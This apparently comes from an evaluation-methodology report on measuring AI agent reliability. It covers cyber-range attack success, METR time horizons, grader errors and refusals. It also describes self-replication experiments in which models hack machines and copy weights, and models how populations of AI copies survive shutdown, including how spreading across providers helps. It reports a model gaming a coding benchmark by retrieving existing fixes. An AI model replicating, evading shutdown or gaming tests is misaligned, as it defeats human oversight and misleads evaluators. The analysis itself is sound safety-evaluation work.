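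Every trial on the range had the same head start, and repeating the trials doesn't remove its effect, so the 23 successes are evidence only about what happens after an attacker gets in. Suppose a model gets into 30% of organisations from outside and then always reaches its goal. It would succeed against all three of three particular organisations 2.7% of the time, but against at least one of thirty almost always. Perfect reliability inside the network leaves getting in as the main obstacle to attacking all three. It hardly changes the chance of succeeding against at least one of thirty, which was likely even if the model sometimes failed after getting in.

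The earlier ranges also assumed that the attacker already had access, so this error doesn't make Zero Energy easier than The Last Ones. Other simplifications do make it easier than a well-run company's network. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well with the software simulating the machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network is small and has no cloud services or real users. As Thesis9 points out, a small network gives an attacker less to search through but also fewer ways in, so its size could make the attack easier or harder.

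This may be why AISI and Irregular appear to disagree. AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra completed it every time. Irregular reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both can be true if "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, so a reader of either evaluation should look for a list of the defences that were switched on.

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore show what a model can do for someone who has bypassed those safeguards or has permission to work without them. They would overstate what an ordinary user could do with the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on high-risk help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. An attacker would have to get past those measures for the whole of a long attack, because the attack ends if the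 company cuts off their account halfway through.

Other omissions could make the results understate what the models can do. A person could have steered the model when it got stuck, and AISI didn't measure how much that would help. Better tools or a larger budget might also have raised the scores. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". If so, the two Astra models could probably complete something harder than Zero Energy, since they already succeeded on it in every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's run of failures also doesn't prove that it can't succeed, and AISI says it might have done so with more time or different prompting.

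OpenAI's highest risk level for cyber capability, Critical, includes the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI judged that its results supported that rating. One success would have been enough to show this ability, but the other eleven are evidence about threats that require the model to succeed every time.

### Whether unreliability was a lasting brake

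In June, Liu and colleagues concluded that existing AI systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. Their evidence was good for the systems they tested. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row on a range that AISI considers significantly harder than The Last Ones.

The comparison across ranges isn't exact, because AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. But results on Zero Energy alone also jumped. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved it, and GPT-6 Astra never failed in a completed trial. Such gains don't always require a new release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a month after the model's launch, succeeded six times, up from three.

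Before April, no model had completed The Last Ones even once, so pass^k was zero for all of them and gave very little warning that one soon would. But the average number of steps completed had been rising for a year and a half. At the same fairly small budget, it rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Evaluators should use end-to-end success to judge whether a threat is feasible today, and also track average steps to judge whether it will be feasible in six months.

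For many real attacks, unreliability was never much of an obstacle. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, and they exploit familiar weaknesses. AI has made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Persistence makes an unreliable tool useful on a parallel pathway, where even April's success rate of three in ten would serve an attacker well.

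Models' inconsistency may still limit attacks that a single alarm would end. The evasion scores barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and AISI has yet to publish a range test with active defenders. But similar evidence from before April that models couldn't complete a 32-step attack was out of date within weeks. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, says that progress in AI models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. A developer that argues a model is safe because it can't consistently evade detection should say which checkpoint it tested and when, and repeat the test on each new checkpoint.

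## Judging whether a model can keep operating on its own for weeks

GPT-6 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardest cyber range took a little under two days. Other threats require an AI system to keep working for much longer. In 2024, METR described one in which a model runs outside anyone's control, acquires its own resources and evades attempts to shut it down. If a single copy has to do all this, the threat is a series pathway with no fixed number of steps. The threat then depends on how long the copy lasts before something goes wrong that it can't repair.

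### What weeks of operation demand

The copy would need to get computing power and keep it, either by paying for it or by holding on to stolen machines. It would have to detect and fix problems such as crashed programs and expired passwords, and keep track of its task over thousands of steps. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues, divides the work into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and persisting there.

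Part of operating for weeks is repeating the same short task, and pass^k measures that reasonably well. If a server's rent is due every day and a model pays it correctly 99% of the time, it has a 74% chance of making 30 payments in a row. But that may overstate its chance of staying in operation, because every trial in a test starts from a clean state, while on day 20 of a real operation the model has to deal with whatever went wrong on the first 19 days. If a missed payment only incurs a late fee, 74% is too low.

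Other work can't be split into repeats of a shorter task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that only someone who knows the earlier attempts can understand.

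METR's time horizons measure ability at long tasks, so they are the obvious evidence to check for weeks of operation. They are easy to misread because they are stated in human working time, not in how long a model can run unattended. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. In what follows, 160 hours means four working weeks of human work, which a model might get through in a few days.

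### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from a time horizon to the chance of success on a longer task. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each further hour of work, however far it has already come. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is its 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

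Ord reasons that a long task may consist of many smaller ones, all of which have to succeed. If the agent can't recover from a failed part, and longer tasks differ only in having more parts, the success rate falls exponentially with length. The formula is p^k with hours in place of trials. Setting it equal to any other success rate q and solving for t gives the horizon for that rate, T50 × ln(q)/ln(0.5).

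Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. With a T50 of 27 hours, a constant failure rate implies:

- an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours;
- a 90% horizon of 4.1 hours;
- a 99% horizon of 23 minutes;
- a 36% chance of completing 40 hours of work;
- a 1.6% chance of completing 160 hours of work.

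Only the 27-hour figure was measured. The other figures come from the model, and if the model were right, a threat that required one copy to work for four weeks without a fatal mistake would look remote for now. But at the recent pace of progress, it wouldn't stay remote for long. AISI calculated that METR's horizons had been doubling about every four months since late 2024, which would take a 27-hour horizon to 160 hours in under a year.

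### Testing the model against measured horizons

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should always be 32% of the 50% horizon. Evaluators can check this because METR has measured both horizons for many models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's essay, and METR's figures for GPT-5 are as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which also estimates what the figures would be without the noise in the human completion times.

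| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 16 min |

The prediction was close for the model Ord examined, but too high for every model in the table. These models failed on fairly short tasks more often than you would expect from their 50% horizons.

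Part of the gap comes from how METR draws its curves. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's standard curve flattens to fit those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both of those maximum changes to Opus 4.6 would bring the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon to about 30%, almost what Ord predicted, so that model's results alone can't settle whether his prediction holds.

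AISI's cyber time horizons are of limited help here. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every eight months. Ord had seen the same pattern in METR's data and pointed out that a constant failure rate would explain it, since halving the rate doubles every horizon. But any curve of success rate against task length that keeps its shape as models improve would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the failure rate is constant.

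The best models almost always solved AISI's longest separate tasks, but none of those tasks exceeded 12 expert-hours, so AISI couldn't find the length at which reliability drops. Under a constant failure rate, 95% success on 12-hour tasks implies a 50% chance of completing a 160-hour task, and 99% implies an 87% chance. Six long tasks are too few to distinguish 95% from 99%. A single failure rate also doesn't fit AISI's results, because Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones, which takes 20 expert-hours, imply a T50 of only 27 hours.

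### A failure rate that falls

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or bed in over time. It adds one number, k (unrelated to the k in pass^k), to the formula:

2^(−(t/T50)^k).

The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

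The human figures were an early reason to doubt that the failure rate is constant. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's 2025 essay gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so the prediction should be 0.4% and the discrepancy is far larger than the essay reports.

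A model's estimated chance of lasting for weeks depends heavily on the choice of curve. All four curves below have a 50% horizon of 27 hours. METR's logistic curve is set to have the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

| Failure rate | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (k = 1.4) | 12 h | 79 min | 0.02% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 8.7 h | 23 min | 1.6% |
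| Falling (k = 0.6) | 4.1 h | 1.4 min | 13% |
| METR's logistic curve | 4.1 h | 3.1 min | 21% |

A failure rate that falls during a task implies that a model will do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than Ord's first essay suggested. People who want a model to do a two-hour job without supervision should therefore be more worried, as should people who fear a model that runs for a month.

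The data don't show which curve is right. When METR tested how well each one predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull curve did about as well as most of the logistic ones. Yet Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. METR's task suite in March also had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so any figure for 160 hours depended on the shape of the curve.

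### Two explanations for the fall

An agent's failure rate might really fall during a task. Many attempts go wrong at the start, when the agent misreads the instructions or can't get the software to run. An agent that gets past that point has a working setup, some notes and a better understanding of the problem.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, as Ord acknowledged in 2025. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant during each task, but its half-life is 100 hours on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the rest. It would succeed on 72% of 10-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same failure rate, that would imply 3.6% success on 100-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 25%, nearly all of them from the easy half.

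METR found a mixture like this on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference matters for an operation that lasts for weeks, because it will probably include both kinds of work. If the agent in the example has to do 50 hours of the easy kind and 50 hours of the hard kind, its chance of success is 2.2%. An evaluator who assumed that the agent became more reliable as it worked would estimate 25%, which is about eleven times too high. To find out which explanation applies, the evaluator could run the same long task many times and record when each trial fails. METR's curves can't distinguish between the explanations because they compare different tasks of different lengths.

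### Recovery and accumulating errors

The ability to correct mistakes raises a model's chance of finishing a long task, but doesn't by itself stop that chance from falling exponentially with the task's length. If an agent with a T50 of 27 hours learned to repair half of the errors that now end its attempts, its failure rate would halve and its chance of completing 160 hours would rise from 1.6% to 13%, but the failure rate would still be constant throughout the task. The chance of success falls more slowly than an exponential only if the agent gets better at avoiding or repairing errors as the task goes on, for example by building tests that catch later mistakes.

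Errors can also make later errors more likely, so that a model's chance of success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time. But when the models couldn't reason before answering, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

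Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with a perfect record, the models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was itself a problem. The more errors the record contained, the worse they did. A model learns to continue text in the way it has been going, so earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Larger models had the same trouble.

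Models that reason before answering were largely immune to the effect. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps in one turn, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Since today's strongest models all reason, the simple form of the effect may matter less. But adding numbers is an easy test of confusion, because the right next step is always the same. A model that mistakenly treats a supplier as paid could reason carefully from that error for days.

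### How far to trust the 27 hours

A small error in T50 becomes a large error in the estimated chance of completing 160 hours of work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. At a constant failure rate, the chance of completing 160 hours would be less than one in a billion at the lower end and 19% at the upper end. A few tasks can also change the horizon estimate a lot. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

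*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If the failure rate per human minute were constant, difficulty would rise within that range too.

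Horizons may also be much shorter outside the benchmark, where tasks are messier and no program checks the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published for real research work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. Research is also a demanding comparison for a system that mainly has to keep itself running, since it is usually easy to tell whether a server is still up.

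### Simulated businesses

The more direct approach is to test a model by having it run something for a long time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI agents a simulated vending machine to manage. Each part of the job is simple, but the agents often performed worse as the run went on.

That result is compatible with the falling failure rate in METR's data, though it looks like the opposite. METR's curve compares separate tasks, each with a fresh start, while a Vending-Bench agent's earlier decisions affect the rest of its run. Vending-Bench is therefore the closer comparison for an AI system that has to operate for weeks. However, the agents in the original test are nearly two years old, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

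*AutoVend* (2026) lists the benchmarks that followed. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in a competitive version, the Arena, several agents each run their own machine. Other benchmarks cover a supermarket or a group of online stores. Most of these benchmarks score an agent by the money it ends up with. *AutoVend* criticises this because a final total shows little about why the agent succeeded or failed.

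An average balance can also hide failures, much as an average number of completed steps can on a cyber range. If ten runs average $1,000, they might all have ended close to that, or five might have ended with $2,000 and the other five gone bankrupt. Using these benchmarks to judge a threat requires the result of every run and the date each failed business stopped working.

With those dates, the evaluator can estimate a failure rate directly. In five runs of 52 simulated weeks, for example, one business might fail in week 10, another in week 30, and three might still be going at the end. The agents would have operated for 196 weeks in total and failed twice, or about once every 98 weeks. At a constant rate, that gives a 96% chance of lasting four weeks and a 59% chance of lasting a year. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the one-sided 95% lower bound on the chance of lasting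 a year is only 19%. If failures cluster late in the runs, the rate isn't constant and the four-week figure is too low.

Even a perfect record on Vending-Bench would not show that a model can keep itself running, because the researchers' software does that for it. The agent never has to find a computer to run on, pay for it or hide on it.

### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench covers that other half, but as separate tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. A pass@10 of 50% requires a success rate of only about 7% per trial. At that rate, a plan that needed four such tasks to succeed without a retry would work about once in 50,000 attempts. The real rates may have been much higher, but pass@10 can't show that.

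Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers.

Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in one trial. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. A trial counted as a success if the copy answered requests. These are some of the results, leaving out trials in which the model refused to take part:

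| Model | Released | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |

The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied its own weights in 9 of 47 trials (19%). Many of its failures were unrelated to hacking. It gained full control of the target in 64% of trials, but the second agent it launched found the files to copy in only 26%.

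Leaving out refusals is reasonable if the user can train them away, as anyone with an open model's weights can try to do. But refusals should count when judging a model that acts on its own initiative. Counting them as failures would cut GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%.

The researchers also let the copies attack further machines. The success rate was 19% for the original, 9% for its copies and 6% for copies of those copies. The rates for copies only count attempts made after the previous step succeeded, so multiplying all three gives the chance of an unbroken chain of three, about one in 1,000. The falling rates don't necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation, because each round used a machine with a different weakness. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed a chain of three across machines in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first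 prompt. That run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

All the targets had one easy weakness and no defences, and the experiment ended once the copies were running. It therefore tested reproduction but not how long a copy lasts.

### Why copies change the answer

The discussion so far assumes that one particular copy has to survive. If a model can copy itself, the threat requires only that at least one copy is running at any given time, so a high failure rate per copy may hardly matter.

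The simplest model of this is a birth-and-death process. Each copy makes new copies at an average rate b and is lost at an average rate d, independently of the others. Call the chance that one copy's descendants eventually die out q. The first thing to happen to the copy is either its loss, with probability d/(b + d), or a successful duplication, with probability b/(b + d). After a duplication there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

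q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] · q².

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If copies are lost at least as fast as they are made, q = 1 and the population is certain to die out. If b is greater than d, the line descending from a single copy dies out with probability d/b. A population that starts with m copies dies out only if all m lines do, which has probability (d/b)^m.

Suppose each copy lasts a week on average and makes two new copies a week, so d/b is 0.5. A given copy has a one-in-three chance of being lost before it reproduces and less than a 2% chance of lasting four weeks. The chance that ten copies all last that long is about 4 in 10^18. But the chance that a population that starts with ten copies ever dies out is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

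Success rates from replication tests help estimate b only when combined with the number of attempts a copy can make. A population can grow only if each copy produces more than one other on average before it is lost. That takes at least 17 attempts per copy at a 6% success rate, and two at 81%. In the three-machine chain, each step took about 54 minutes, so 17 attempts might take only 15 hours. Targets are probably scarcer than time, because each one needs hardware powerful enough to run the AI model. As the copies use up the suitable machines, b falls, and the simple model of growth no longer applies.

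### Losses that hit every copy

The 0.1% also depends on copies failing independently, and copies of one model are far from independent. They have the same blind spots and may rely on the same stolen account, cloud provider or software flaw, so one security update could remove them all.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that some shared cause destroys the whole population early on.

| Copies at the start | Chance of dying out, independent losses | With a 5% chance of a shared failure |
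|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30 | practically 0% | 5.0% |

Going from one copy to ten helps a lot, but going from ten to thirty achieves almost nothing, because only the shared cause of failure is left. If that cause has a 5% chance of occurring each week, the population's chance of surviving is at most 81% over four weeks and 26% over half a year, regardless of its size. The population has to survive every week, so the threat is again a series pathway, with the whole population in place of the single copy.

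Copies spread across different providers, accounts and kinds of software would share fewer causes of failure, but would be harder for a model to set up. An evaluator can test for shared causes in a simulated network by closing one account or fixing one flaw partway through a trial, then counting the copies still running a day later.

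## Checking whether failures come from the model or from the test

Pass^k counts every failure against the model, including failures that the test caused. A badly written task, a crashed server or a limit on computation can cause a failure in a trial the model would otherwise have passed. A few such failures hardly lower an average score, but they can lower pass^k a lot, because one failure makes a whole set of k trials count as failed.

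If a grader wrongly fails a share f of successful trials at random, it multiplies pass^k by (1 − f)^k. These are the best scores that a perfect model could then get:

| Successful trials wrongly failed | pass@1 | pass^8 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 82% |
| 2% | 98% | 85% | 67% |
| 5% | 95% | 66% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 43% | 12% |

Pass@8 would be over 99.99% in every row, so an evaluator who is used to pass@k may never have noticed the problem.

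Broken tasks lower pass^k less than random errors do. If 5% of the tasks are impossible to pass and the grader is otherwise accurate, a perfect model's pass^8 is 95%, the same as its average pass rate. The two kinds of error also look different in the results, because every model fails a broken task on every trial, while random errors cause single failures in otherwise perfect records.

With only one task, each grade matters even more. If a model has eight recorded successes in ten trials, correcting one success that was wrongly graded as a failure raises its estimated pass^8 from 2.2% to 20%.

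Evaluators should make the following checks in order, because rerunning a trial with a larger budget is pointless if the grader would fail it anyway.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and graders | All models fail a task, or stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones | Correct the task or grader, then regrade or rerun every trial it affected |
| Infrastructure | A trial has no grade, or ends with an error in the test's own software | Run a replacement and report the interrupted trial |
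| Limits on effort | Failed trials reach the limit while the model is still making progress | Raise the budget or improve the tools until the success rate levels off |
| Refusals | The model declines the task or stops using its tools | Switch off the safeguards, or report refusals separately |

### Errors in tasks and graders

When Yao and colleagues built tau-bench, they tested gpt-4o once on each of 115 retail tasks and read the transcripts of all 40 failures. Four failures came from typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then corrected. If gpt-4o would otherwise have succeeded on those four, the test had wrongly marked as failures about 5% of the trials it should have passed. But because the errors affected only four of the 115 tasks, they could have lowered pass^8 by at most 3.5 percentage points.

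The airline tasks had far more errors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They had two AI models judge the transcripts without seeing the grades, and then checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

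Excluding those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents averaged a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks, which made up half of the benchmark.

Dropping the tasks that agents fail will raise the score even if nothing is wrong with those tasks. The manual checks give some protection against this. A team at Amazon that had audited the tasks earlier agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50, but these careful reviewers disagreed on the other nine. An evaluator who excludes tasks should list them and report pass^k with and without them.

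Kirgis and colleagues' rule for the AI judges also works for human reviewers. A failure counts as the benchmark's fault only if the agent broke no explicit rule, reasonably followed the user's instructions, and failed because of an identifiable error in the task or its answer key. Newer benchmarks also need this check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken.

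A benchmark can record a trial as a failure because the grader never ran. Yangze Liu's *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined two agents on Princeton's tau-bench airline leaderboard, where the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. A general-purpose agent often finished without triggering the grader, so the software graded 51% of its trials and stored the rest as failures. The software graded 98% of trials for the other agent, which was written for the benchmark. If grades were missing at random, even a perfect agent with 51% of its trials graded would have had a pass^8 below 1%.

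Liu graded the missing trials using the benchmark's own rule. This raised the general agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the 41 tasks that involve the database and closed the 13-point gap between the two agents. Princeton reproduced the error and in October 2026 marked the general agent's scores as lower bounds. Publishing the share of trials that received a grade would have exposed the problem immediately.

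Changing the grader can also change old results. Liu regraded 800 saved airline trials from τ²-bench with a newer version of its grader, and 77 grades changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. An evaluator who compares two models' pass^k should therefore use the same version of the grader for both.

### Trials that pass when they should fail

A test that passes trials it should fail inflates pass^k. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

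The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any k. That is higher than gpt-4o's original average of 35.2% on the airline tasks. Evaluators can easily find this flaw by running a do-nothing agent before testing any models, and any task it passes needs a stricter grader.

The same flaw affects Liu's correction, because most of the general agent's gain came from tasks that can be passed without changing the database. On tasks that required a change, the general agent's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

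Leaked answers are another source of false passes. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers found the leak through automated log analysis and would have missed it by looking only at accuracy. Such leaks especially distort pass^k because the answer is available on every trial. If a leak raises a model's success rate on a task from 50% to 100%, pass^8 rises from 0.4% to 100%.

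Models can also find the answers themselves. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving an existing fix. After Cursor hid the code's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the tasks were all equally hard, that would cut pass^8 from 33% to 8%. (Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet.)

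### Interrupted runs and other infrastructure faults

Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy as a failure changes its record from eleven successes in eleven trials to eleven in twelve. That cuts the estimated pass^8 from 100% to 33% and its one-sided 95% lower bound from 11% to 4%.

An evaluator should exclude a run only if the fault had nothing to do with the model's actions. A run stopped by a power cut at the data centre can be excluded, but a run in which the model crashed its own machine by filling the disk counts as a failure. The evaluator should write this rule before the test, and someone who doesn't know how well the run was going should apply it.

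Even a fair rule can bias the result if failed runs take longer. For example, a model might succeed 80% of the time, taking 10 hours when it succeeds and 40 when it fails. If a fault has a 1% chance of stopping the run in each hour, it will stop a larger share of the runs that would have failed. Excluding interrupted runs would then raise the apparent success rate to 84% and pass^8 from 17% to 26%. Counting them as failures would lower pass^8 to 8%. In this case, reporting both figures gives a range that contains the right answer.

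Leaving out whole tasks has a more limited effect. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. The 23 missing problems could have changed pass^k for the full benchmark by at most 4.6 percentage points.

Faults that don't stop the run are harder to notice. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the simulated services in *Claw-Eval*'s office-work tasks unreliable. Each call had up to a 60% chance of returning an error or being delayed by a few seconds. Over three trials per task, pass@3 stayed almost the same, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. An unreliable test network could therefore make a capable model look inconsistent.

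However, the evaluator should keep faults that a real attacker would also face, such as slow servers and dropped connections, because a model that can't recover from them is less dangerous.

Computing resources can have a similar effect. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran a set of command-line tasks at six resource levels and found a 6-point gap in scores between the lowest and highest. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped the agents solve problems they couldn't solve before.

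### Limits on effort

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use in each trial. On AISI's first two cyber ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and an attacker could get them without special skill, just by paying for more tokens.

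For its shorter, separate hacking tasks, AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. It says both choices understate what models can do. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Those are good reasons to keep the limit when tracking a trend, but a test of whether a threat is feasible should allow as many tokens as an attacker could afford.

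If a model always succeeds when it has enough tokens, but one run in ten needs more than the limit allows, its average success rate is 90% and its pass^8 is 43%.

Giving every model the same limit doesn't make the test equally fair to all of them. When Ye and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning allowed from low to high, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points on pass^3, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7.

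Larger token budgets also mean fewer trials for the same money. For three older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Five runs are too few for an unbiased estimate of pass^8. If the evaluator can't afford both a realistic budget and many trials, the realistic budget should usually come first, because extra trials at a small budget only give a more precise estimate of performance under an unrealistic limit. The published result should include the token limit, as in NIST's report that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts "within the 100M token limit".

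The tools and instructions around the model can hold it back in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers who raised scores on a hacking test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes two agents that used a tool on fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to use one every turn. A different prompt might have fixed that.

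### Refusals

When a model refuses to attack a network, its safeguards have worked, at least with that prompt, but the refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test of nine models on 71 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. AISI read them and found that 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model was typically entering its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, so the software marked them as wrong answers and the run continued. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

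The effect of refusals on pass^k depends on whether they occur at random or always on the same tasks. If a model could solve every task but randomly refuses 30% of attempts, its pass^8 is 6%. If it instead refuses the same 30% of tasks every time and no others, its pass^8 is 70%.

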